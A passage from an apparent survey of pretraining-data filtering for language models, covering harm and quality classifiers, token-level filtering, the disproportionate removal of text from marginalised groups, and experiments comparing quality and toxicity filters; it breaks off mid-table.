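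Eleven of the researchers' colleagues checked the ranking by labelling samples. Of the documents marked for removal, roughly the top tenth by score, 9.4% were harmful, compared with 0.7% of the documents to be kept. Another 5.9% of those marked for removal discussed harmful views without endorsing them, or argued against them, and 83% were harmless.

Precision is the share of removed documents that are unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter removes. Precision here was about 9%. If the samples were typical, removing the top tenth would have removed about 61% of the harmful documents. The cutoff of −4.0 removed a smaller group, which may have had higher precision and lower recall.

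The method found mostly text that Perspective had scored below 0.5, so the two detectors were flagging different text. Models trained on text filtered this way produced less toxic output, by Perspective's measure, than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered with the word list alone.

Ngo and colleagues describe several weaknesses in their method. Models of 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find text related to the phrases, so the method needs a fairly large model to process the corpus. The model was given only the start of each document, so it could miss anything further down. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because news sites made up so much of the corpus. The method can also be used to filter according to any values, so a government could write trigger phrases for its opponents' views.

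### A word list followed by a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* combines two detectors to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The first is a word list written with help from a language model. The researchers started with 15,231 scientific papers that experts had flagged as containing such knowledge. They asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to extract the technical terms in each paper that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text, and then to confirm that each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. They also compared the flagged papers with other biology papers, and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the flagged ones.

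The resulting 6,178 terms include "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics", which is in the name of many university departments. Because one match is weak evidence, the pipeline sends a document to the second stage only if it contains two or more terms, and keeps all others without further checks. Of about 410 million pretraining documents, about 35 million (8.42%) had two or more terms. This stage only searches for strings of text, so it needs little compute and runs on ordinary processors.

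The second stage uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classification. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web as a lecture or an exam, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added ordinary web pages that Llama had labelled. ModernBERT scores a long document in chunks, and the pipeline removes the document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

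The word list reduces computation, because without it the classifier would have to process about twelve times as many documents. The classifier keeps harmless text that the word list alone would remove. For the last part of training, the researchers used annealing data, a mixture with more science. Removing every document with two or more terms from the list would have cut 9.36% of this data. Adding the classifier lowered the cut to 4.96%.

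Building and running the whole pipeline took 0.83% as much computation as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Most of that computation was for labeling and rewriting the classifier's training documents with Llama. Running the classifier over the corpus took about 0.25%. Without the word list, it would have taken about 3%, assuming that documents with two or more terms were of typical length. These percentages should be smaller for larger models, because the computation needed to filter a corpus does not depend on the size of the model trained on it.

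Some of the text that both stages removed was obviously harmless. It included an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. The researchers deliberately erred towards removing too much. They did not measure the filter's precision and recall on the training corpora, which would have required labelling many documents.

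### Removing tokens instead of documents

All the filters described so far remove whole documents or sites, which wastes text when the unwanted part is short. If a 10,000-word history of a war contains 200 words on how to make a chemical weapon, these filters can only remove that passage by discarding the other 9,800 words, which are harmless.

Models can learn from even short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in otherwise English documents. A document filter strict enough to catch those phrases would also remove a great deal of English, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Medicine was the forget domain, which they wanted to keep out of the model. Related fields such as biology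 were the retain domain, which they wanted to leave intact.

In one study, researchers needed labels for single tokens to filter out medical text, but people rarely label tokens by hand. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the activity inside a language model into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Other language models described the features and picked out about 600 medical ones. The researchers labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly. They then labelled neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that all of "insert the catheter" could count as medical, not just "catheter".

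Running the autoencoder over a full corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Their final version, based on a model with 224 million parameters, scored 0.894 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters, scored 0.812.

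Once the classifier has labelled the tokens, a developer can deal with the medical ones in two ways. The first is to mask their loss. The training loss for a passage becomes

*L* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *m<sub>i</sub>* log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th token and *m<sub>i</sub>* is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. In the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and drove home", the model gets no training in predicting "inserted the catheter". It still reads those words before predicting "and drove home".

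The second way is to mask the loss and also replace each medical token with a placeholder, which keeps the token out of the model's input. Masking alone keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical words from using them as context. Placeholders prevent this but leave gaps in the text.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained 521-million-parameter models on the filtered data. When the two methods worsened prediction of medical text equally, token filtering worsened prediction of biology text less than document filtering did.

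### Thresholds and rare harms

Lowering the threshold for removal raises a filter's recall but usually lowers its precision. *Deep Ignorance* set its classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so the filter could remove a document even if the classifier gave it a very low probability of being harmful. The filter removed 4.96% of annealing documents at this threshold, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

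Precision also depends on how rare the unwanted text is. If a share *π* of documents is harmful, and a filter removes a share *R* of the harmful documents and a share *F* of the harmless ones, then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

The blocklist filter in the invented example at the start had a precision of 31% on a corpus where 1% of documents were harmful. If 0.1% were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of about 4%, meaning that about 24 of every 25 documents it removed would be harmless. A classifier that looks accurate on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents can therefore have low precision on web data.

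### Noisy labels

Rathi and Radford tested how much errors in a detector's labels weaken a filter. Their best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. They added errors by flipping the classifier's labels at random. Flipping 10% of them raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. Filtering became much less effective as errors increased, and the first added errors did the most damage.

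A lower threshold can partly make up for a poor classifier. It makes the filter more aggressive, so the filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the rest. Rathi and Radford found that larger models could learn enough from the remaining text to predict other subjects well while predicting medical text poorly. At any given size, however, aggressive filtering made models worse at the subjects they were supposed to keep. Lowering the threshold therefore works best for a developer with plenty of computing power and text.

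The researchers trained token filters on cheaper labels by giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document. These filters were only slightly worse than those trained on labels for individual tokens. The researchers also used labels from weak classifiers to train stronger ones. The stronger token classifier outperformed the weak one, but the stronger document classifier did worse than the weak classifier that labelled its data.

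Random errors are probably an easier test than a real classifier's errors. A real classifier may miss the same kind of passage every time, which would leave a whole topic in the training data, whereas random errors would leave only scattered pieces of it.

### Harms that nobody listed

A blocklist filter keeps any text its detector does not recognise, so a word list misses a new slur until someone adds it. Ngo and colleagues warn that their method may miss harmful text about events more recent than the detecting model's training data, but they suggest rerunning it with new phrases as new rhetoric appears. The ModernBERT classifier was trained only on English text, so its scores for other languages are unreliable.

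Even a classifier that perfectly identifies text about a subject may miss some text that improves a model's ability in that subject, because a model may learn from text that never mentions it. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies tokens about medicine, while the aim is to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, which overlaps only partly with text about medicine.

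### What developers disclose

*Deep Ignorance* cites statements by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that they filter pretraining data for harmful content. As of 2025, none of the four companies had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or how they checked the result.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives more detail about quality filtering than about safety filtering. For safety, Reflection says it filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, scrubbed sensitive personal information, and removed duplicates to make the model less likely to memorise text. Reflection leaves detectors tailored to individual harms for future work. The report doesn't name the safety detectors, or give their thresholds or the amount of text they removed. By contrast, it states that a filter for blank scanned pages had 98.2% precision and 96.5% recall.

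## Whose writing each filter removes

A filter with a low overall error rate can still have a much higher one for a particular dialect, subject or group of people. Researchers look for such differences by comparing how often filters remove text by or about different groups. They also test how well models predict each group's text after being trained to avoid toxic language.

### Dialect and the C4 word list

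Dodge and colleagues compared their two versions of C4, with and without the word list, to see whose English the list removed. They sorted pages with a dialect model that earlier researchers had built from 60 million tweets, their locations, and census data on race and ethnicity. The word list removed 42% of the pages that the model labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of white-aligned pages and 7.2% of the rest.

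African American English has its own grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same dialect model to 12 corpora and found that the word list cut the dialect's share of C4 from an already small 0.11% of pages to 0.07%.

The model's labels for African American English are unreliable. Three native speakers of the dialect read 1,054 of the labelled texts from C4. They found identifiable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model had given a 50 to 60% probability of being in it, but in only 23% of those to which it had given a probability above 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

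The 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how much African American writing the list removed. It shows that the list removed pages with a certain vocabulary at a much higher rate than others, and many of those pages were not in the dialect. Deas and colleagues found some independent evidence of a real loss by running a second classifier, which detects 17 grammatical features of the dialect. Every feature was less frequent after filtering, and omission of "is" or "are" also became much less common relative to the other features.

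Dodge and colleagues also searched for mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to have been removed. When the researchers read a sample of the removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were the kind of text the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

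### People named in the removed text

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) studied whom web pages were about rather than who wrote them. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from a 2024 Common Crawl archive, found people's names in the text, and matched the names to a database that records gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

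They then applied seven filters. Two were word lists: the C4 list and a version of the Hatebase slur list. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective, profanity-check (which the makers of the Pile used) and Dolma's fastText classifier. The last two were GPT-3-style quality classifiers, one with Wikipedia as its reference set and one with OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText. The table gives the percentage of mentions of each group that each filter removed.

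| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
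| Quality classifier (OpenWebText) | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters consistently remove women more than men. The pattern is clear for the C4 list, profanity-check and the fastText classifier. It is weaker for Perspective, whose rates hardly differ, and for the Hatebase list, which removed post-colonial men slightly more often than Western women.

Part of the gap comes from pornography. Among Western women mentioned in the text that the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which was not among the five most common for Western women overall. For men, the occupations in the removed text were much the same as in the whole sample. A developer may want to remove pornography, so the higher removal rate for women is not all error.

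The quality classifiers removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women, but they removed so much text that they cut far more mentions of women than any harm filter did. By the table's figures, the OpenWebText classifier would raise women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 24.7% while cutting mentions of women by a third. The C4 list would lower women's share only to 21.2% and cut mentions of women by 4%. Which filter is worse for women depends on whether a model learns more from proportions or from the amount of text.

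The harm filters often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the 459 sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 36% of the 2,649 that the fastText classifier flagged. The C4 word list mostly matched sexual words, while the most frequent matches for the Hatebase list included "slave" and "blacks". A developer who replaces one harm filter with another may therefore remove different people's text without changing the total much.

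A follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested two word lists and two toxicity classifiers on names and on general words for gender and nationality. It used 72,659 sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged. The C4 list had flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It had flagged 61% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary text, because every sentence had already set off some filter. The Hatebase list flagged a smaller share of the transgender mentions (3.5%) than of the non-transgender mentions (5.7%), because it contains no words specific to transgender people.

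Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged, including a description of a film's "African-American drag queen". The researchers had picked many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on, so the students probably saw more doubtful cases than they would have in a random sample.

### What happens to the trained models

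Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested whether such gaps carry over from data to models. They pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 that excluded documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These filters kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively. The strictest filter removes even text that Perspective rates as only 6% likely to be toxic.

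For each group, the researchers measured how much higher a filtered model's loss was than an unfiltered model's on the same text, because some text is harder to predict to begin with. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 nats per token. The filtered models had higher losses on both, but the increase was larger for actresses.

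Filtering can also hurt a group that starts with an advantage. The unfiltered model had a lower loss on text about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on text about European Americans (3.68), yet filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model's loss was already higher on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on white-aligned tweets (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

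Some of this damage may come from training on less text. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Training another model on a random 22% of C4 would help show how much of the extra loss for each group comes from what Perspective removed rather than from the smaller corpus.

Perspective also distorted how the results were measured. Welbl and colleagues gave the most strictly filtered model the beginnings of tweets and had it write 25 continuations of each. Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African American English tweets and 14% of the white-aligned ones. Human raters found no such gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. In a separate test on web text, 30% of the continuations that Perspective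 scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger gaps, though they did not filter pretraining data. They started with GPT-2 and either fine-tuned it on harmless comments or used a toxicity model to steer or select its output. Their test included harmless tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in white-aligned English that had the same content.

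Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, in which each doubling corresponds to one more bit per token. A steering method called PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 (roughly 1 bit) on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 (roughly 2 bits) on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. Another method, GeDi, has adjustable steering strength. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

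Xu and colleagues attribute the gaps to the labels used to train the toxicity models. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. Much abuse is also aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" often appear in comments labelled toxic, and a model can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. A pretraining filter trained on similar labels would inherit both problems, though it might not cause gaps as large as those from steering.

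A small loss gap doesn't prove that a model treats groups alike. Welbl and colleagues show this for output filtering, where a program rejects some of what a model writes. Suppose the program accepts every possible text *x* with probability at least *ε*. If the model alone writes *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the filtered system writes it with probability of at least *εp*(*x*). For a text of *n* tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most

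−(ln *ε*) / *n*.

If the program accepts 1% of texts about actresses and all other texts, the filtered system could write about actresses up to a hundred times less often. Yet the loss on a text of 100 tokens would rise by no more than 0.046 per token. The proof doesn't cover pretraining filters, but Welbl and colleagues think similar caution applies to them.

### Whose writing resembles the reference set

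Quality classifiers make errors that can't be traced to a list of bad words. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same kind of writing and each comes from a known place.

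The researchers compared schools' average scores with local conditions using a regression, which estimates the effect of each condition while holding the others fixed. Each of the following went with a score about 1 percentage point higher:

- a county population 14 percentage points more urban
- 17 percentage points more adults with degrees
- homes worth twice as much
- a school four times the size

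Each effect is small, and all the conditions together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Combined, though, they can make a sizable difference. The same regression predicts that a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in a wholly rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. Under GPT-3's random cutoff, an article scoring 0.41 has a 1.5% chance of being kept, compared with 0.8% for one scoring 0.30.

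Subject and style affected the score more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. These differences are consistent with a reference set full of news, encyclopedia articles and books.

The classifier's scores mostly did not agree with other judgments of writing quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets got similar scores. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the classifier's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which drew on personal experience. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score below fan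 fiction.

*AboutMe* extends the question to adults and to more filters. Its researchers collected 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner, and extracted each owner's interests, occupation and location. They scored another page from each site with ten filters: four quality classifiers, a measure of how predictable the page is to a language model trained on Wikipedia, a set of hand-written rules, and four programs that identify English.

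Researchers compared the classifiers by removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and checking which groups lost more than 10% of theirs. A classifier modelled on GPT-3's removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents'. When the researchers kept only the top 10% instead, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained, along with 37% of game developers'. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone most favoured sopranos, conductors and composers, and removed about a fifth of the pages by wedding planners and by women who described themselves as "mama" or "momma". Pages by people in less prestigious occupations got slightly lower scores, but the subject of a website usually predicted its score better than who owned it or where they lived.

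Nearly every filter removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had guessed the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. The scores also had no significant relationship with a country's economic output, though one had been expected.

Location mattered most for the programs that identify English. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, and Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers adjusted for subject and length. Some of these pages were bilingual, and others were in English but full of local names that the programs mistook for another language.

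Quality filtering seems to reduce African American English more than the C4 word list does. Deas and colleagues' dialect model labelled about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb as African American English, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset, a drop of about thirtyfold. The word list cut the dialect's share of C4 by about a third. The labels are unreliable in both comparisons, but their errors would have to differ greatly between the two to explain so large a gap.

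There is weak evidence of the same pattern for queer slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of such slang, compares how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma predicts each term with the quality and toxicity scores that Dolma's filters give to text containing it. The model was worse at predicting terms that appeared in text with low quality scores, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, and unusual text may be both hard to predict and scored as low quality whether or not a filter removed it.

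### Two kinds of error and their repair

Blocklist errors cluster around particular words and topics, so a developer can often find them by reading what the filter removed. If "gay" causes false positives, the developer can drop it from the list or add harmless examples of it to the classifier's training data. A quality classifier's errors are harder to trace because it lowers the scores of whole styles of writing, and no single word is responsible. For example, a first-person essay by a student at a small rural school scores slightly lower for each of several reasons. Changing the reference set helps some writers and hurts others, as the different results for game developers and sopranos suggest.

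OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a way to correct bias that filtering introduced in an image generator. Classifiers used to remove sexual and violent images had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. A model trained on the filtered images produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI then trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and weighted each remaining image by the ratio of the first probability to the second, so an image with an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered data got a weight of four. With these weights, the frequency of both words was within about 1% of its original level, and a model fine-tuned with them behaved more like the unfiltered model on the examples that had shown bias.

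Reweighting can restore proportions but not the deleted text. To undo a thirtyfold fall in African American English, a developer would have to count each surviving page about thirty times, and the data would still include only the few pages that a classifier rated educational. The method seems better suited to mild imbalances like the one in DALL·E 2's captions.

Dodge and colleagues recommend giving up word lists, which would restore the lost pages but also the pornography that the lists remove. Gururangan and colleagues suggest collecting text from underrepresented writers and a wider range of genres. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often each list flags different groups and to consult the people affected. Xu and colleagues propose better toxicity labels and note that existing methods for training on biased labels are far from perfect. None of these four studies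 pretrained a language model to test whether its proposal would narrow the gaps.

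## Both filters tested on the same corpora

Most pretraining experiments test one kind of filter at a time, and their results are hard to compare because they use different corpora, models and benchmarks. Longpre and colleagues applied a quality filter and a toxicity filter to the same corpus and trained otherwise identical models on the filtered versions. On average, quality filtering improved question answering and toxicity filtering made it worse. Toxicity filtering also greatly reduced how often the models wrote toxic text, but made them slightly worse at recognising it.

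### The design

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on a version of C4 or the Pile. They removed near-duplicates from both corpora. Their copy of C4 had not gone through the usual banned-word filter, so it contained more text for the toxicity filter to detect.

The quality filter uses the classifier that Google built for its earlier language models GLaM and PaLM. This simple model scores a document by its words and was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites from other web pages. The toxicity filter uses Perspective. Both filters drop documents that score above a threshold, so the experiment compares filtering by quality with filtering by toxicity more than it compares excluding documents by default with keeping them by default.

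The researchers also built an inverse filter for each classifier. The inverse quality filter removed the best-scoring 27% of C4, and the inverse toxicity filter removed the least toxic 8%. These filters help separate the effect of removing particular text from the effect of removing any text at all. The researchers also tested the C4 word list as a separate filter, and used another group of models to study the effect of the data's age.

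Every model trained for 88,064 steps on batches of 4,096 sequences of up to 512 tokens each, or at most about 185 billion tokens. Unfiltered C4 has 226 billion, so the baseline model did not complete one pass through it.

To test question answering, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the Natural Questions dataset and measured its performance on 27 datasets, grouped by the kind of text or reasoning involved. They fine-tuned every model the same way, so they attribute any systematic differences to pretraining.

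### Question answering

The table gives the average change in question-answering scores relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Filter | Retention | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality | 84% | +1.0% |
| Quality | 73% | +1.2% |
| Quality | 46% | +0.7% |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Toxicity | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity | 86% | −1.2% |
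| Toxicity | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity | 61% | −2.7% |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7% |

The mildest quality filter improved the model most. Stricter ones gave at most half that gain, but even the filter that discarded more than half of the corpus left the model slightly better than the baseline. The mildest toxicity filter made almost no difference, and each stricter one made the model worse.

The quality filter that kept 73% of the text (166 billion tokens) and the toxicity filter that kept 76% (171 billion) led to results 3.2 percentage points apart. The results for the filters that kept 84% and 86% differ by 2.2 points in the same direction. The inverse quality filter and the ordinary one both kept 73%, but the inverse filter's model scored 4.3 points lower. The amount of text removed can't explain these gaps, so they must come from which text each filter removed or from chance.

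Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity filtering may have hurt question answering by leaving less training data. Their training settings suggest that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. Each model trained on 185 billion tokens, so it needed to repeat text only if the filter left less than that. The toxicity filter at 86% left 194 billion tokens, yet the model trained on that text did 1.2% worse than the baseline. The strictest quality filter left only 103 billion, so the model went through the text about 1.8 times, and it still did better than the baseline. Filtering may also have reduced the variety of the text, even where it left enough to avoid repetition.

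A summary table in Longpre and colleagues' 2024 revision gives −2.7% for the toxicity filter at 76%. This looks like a copying error, because the last two figures in that row match those for the filter at 61%, and the full results in the same version give −2.1% for the filter at 76%, with books left out of the average.

### Books and other exceptions

The averages hide large differences between groups of questions. The next table compares three filters that kept similar amounts of C4. "Contrast sets" are existing questions that people altered to make them harder.

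| Questions | Quality (73%) | Inverse quality (73%) | Toxicity (76%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −0.3% | −5.0% | −4.2% |
| Web | +0.8% | −4.5% | −2.4% |
| Books | −3.5% | +2.1% | −0.9% |
| Biomedical | +1.8% | −2.2% | −3.3% |
| Academic | +1.0% | −2.7% | −1.1% |
| Common sense | +1.9% | +1.2% | −0.3% |
| Contrast sets | +6.8% | −6.4% | −0.1% |

Books are the only group here for which the quality filter did worse than the toxicity filter. The loss reached 6.7% when the quality filter kept 46% of the text. This is odd because the quality classifier was trained partly on books and should favour similar text.

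However, the books group contains only one dataset, NarrativeQA, which also gave a strange result in another experiment, where its score rose by 1.0% after the researchers removed all the books from the Pile. One dataset and one training run per filter are too little evidence to conclude that quality filtering makes models worse at understanding books. The 2024 version leaves the books results out of its tables.

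Quality filtering also helped little on questions about Wikipedia, where scores fell at three of the four thresholds. At the mildest threshold, scores rose 6.1% on biomedical questions and 6.4% on academic ones, even though the classifier gives biomedical and academic writing low quality scores. Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers can't use the quality scores of text about a subject to predict whether a quality filter will help with that subject. They suggest that performance on Wikipedia and web questions depends more on keeping the best text than on removing the worst, since the inverse filter sharply lowered scores on both.

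Some of the variation is probably chance. The quality filter produced a gain of 6.4% on academic questions, then a loss of 0.3% when it removed another 7% of the corpus, and a gain of 1.0% when it removed still more. The steady decline in the averages under toxicity filtering is better evidence than any single group's result.

### Writing toxic text and recognising it

To measure toxic generation, Longpre and colleagues used the base models without fine-tuning. They had each model write 25 continuations of each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of excerpts from web pages. They calculated the share of prompts for which Perspective gave at least one continuation a score of 0.5 or more, counting toxic and harmless prompts separately. In a third test, they used prompts that mention gender, race or religion and measured the share of all continuations that were toxic.

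The researchers measured how well each model identifies toxic text by fine-tuning it on three labelled datasets: Social Bias Frames, Toxigen and DynaHate. They scored each model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one. AUC is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

The table shows the average percentage change across these tests, relative to unfiltered C4. A positive number is an improvement in the identification results but means more toxic text in the generation results.

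| Filter | Retention | Identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 91% | −0.1% | +7.3% |
| Quality | 84% | +1.1% | +10.4% |
| Quality | 73% | +1.2% | +11.1% |
| Quality | 46% | +1.8% | +9.6% |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −0.9% | +9.7% |
| Toxicity | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Toxicity | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
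| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Word list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Under the strictest toxicity filter, the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 41.8% to 19.8%. For toxic prompts it fell from 84.6% to 55.0%, so the model could still write toxic text. The model also became worse at identifying toxic text, mostly on DynaHate, which contains examples written to fool classifiers. AUC fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6 on DynaHate's two test sets, and by less than 2 points on each of the other two datasets.

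The trade-off was milder on the Pile. The strictest toxicity filter kept 60% of that corpus, reduced toxic generation by 31.1% and worsened identification by 2.7%.

The word list had to remove more text than Perspective to get a similar reduction in toxic generation. On C4, the list removed 21% of the tokens and reduced toxic generation by 25.6%, while Perspective removed 14% and reduced it by 23.8%. On the Pile, the list removed 29% for a reduction of 28.0%, and Perspective removed 19% for a reduction of 26.7%. However, Perspective also scored the models' output, which gives the Perspective filter an advantage because it removes the kind of text that the test counts as toxic.

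Removing the least toxic 8% of C4 gave the best toxicity identification scores of any toxicity filter, but also the most toxic generation. Longpre and colleagues recommend this inverse filtering to developers who want a model for detecting toxic text, such as a content moderation tool. They also argue that pretraining should aim for good identification, because developers have other ways to reduce toxic generation later. A later paper, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), reports that adding toxic data to pretraining can make later detoxification more effective.

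### Conflicting captions and two baselines

Longpre and colleagues write in a chart caption that quality filtering improves identification, but in the caption to the detailed results they write that it makes identification worse. The numbers support the first caption, since identification improved at three of the four thresholds and barely changed at the mildest. Nearly all of the gain was on DynaHate, where the strictest quality filter raised the AUC from 87.4 to 89.9 on one test set and from 83.5 to 86.6 on the other.

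The detailed results also give a rough idea of how much chance matters. They include two sets of baseline scores for unfiltered C4, one listed beside the quality filters and the other beside the toxicity filters. The two sets should match, but the AUC on Social Bias Frames is 93.1 in one and 91.2 in the other. The average over all four identification test sets differs by about 0.1 points. If the quality filters were compared with the baseline listed beside the toxicity filters, the three stricter ones would still show gains of about 1.0 to 1.6%.

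The increase in toxic generation is less certain. Much of it comes from prompts that mention gender, race or religion, where the share of toxic continuations rose from 3.4% to between 3.8% and 4.3% under quality filtering. The rise is small in percentage points but large relative to the 3.4% baseline, and the margins of error, 0.6 to 0.8 points either way, overlap. Against the other baseline, which has a share of 3.9%, quality filtering would raise the combined toxic generation score by about 3 to 6%, rather than 7 to 11%.

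### Why quality filtering might increase toxic generation

One possible explanation is that quality filters favour text like books, which also tends to score high on toxicity. Longpre and colleagues report that books in the Pile have 1.9 times the corpus's average quality score, 3.5 times its average toxicity score and 4.3 times its average profanity score.

This explanation fits less well for C4, the web-page corpus on which the researchers tested the quality filter. High-quality pages in C4 have about 1.1 times the average toxicity score, and low-quality pages have about 0.9 times the average. Quality filtering would therefore make the training text only slightly more toxic.

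News may play a similar role on the web. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) classified pages from more than 90 Common Crawl archives by subject, type of writing, quality and toxicity. Pages on "sensitive subjects" had the third-highest share of high-quality text, after technical subjects such as science and health. Most were news articles, including reports on wars and protests, which can also score as toxic. Parmar and colleagues suggest that this is why toxicity filtering made models less accurate in earlier studies, but they did not test this by training models with and without these articles.

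The inverse quality filter also increased toxic generation, by 9.7%, and neither books nor news can explain that increase. If keeping high-quality text makes a model write more toxic text, removing it should make it write less. Longpre and colleagues call the result unexpected and conclude that a single quality score can't account for it. If the baseline was unusually low on the third test, that would explain part of the increase for both filters.

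### Removing whole sources

In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and trained a separate model with each group removed. This method filters by a list of sources and uses no classifier.

| Source removed | Retention | Question answering | Identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
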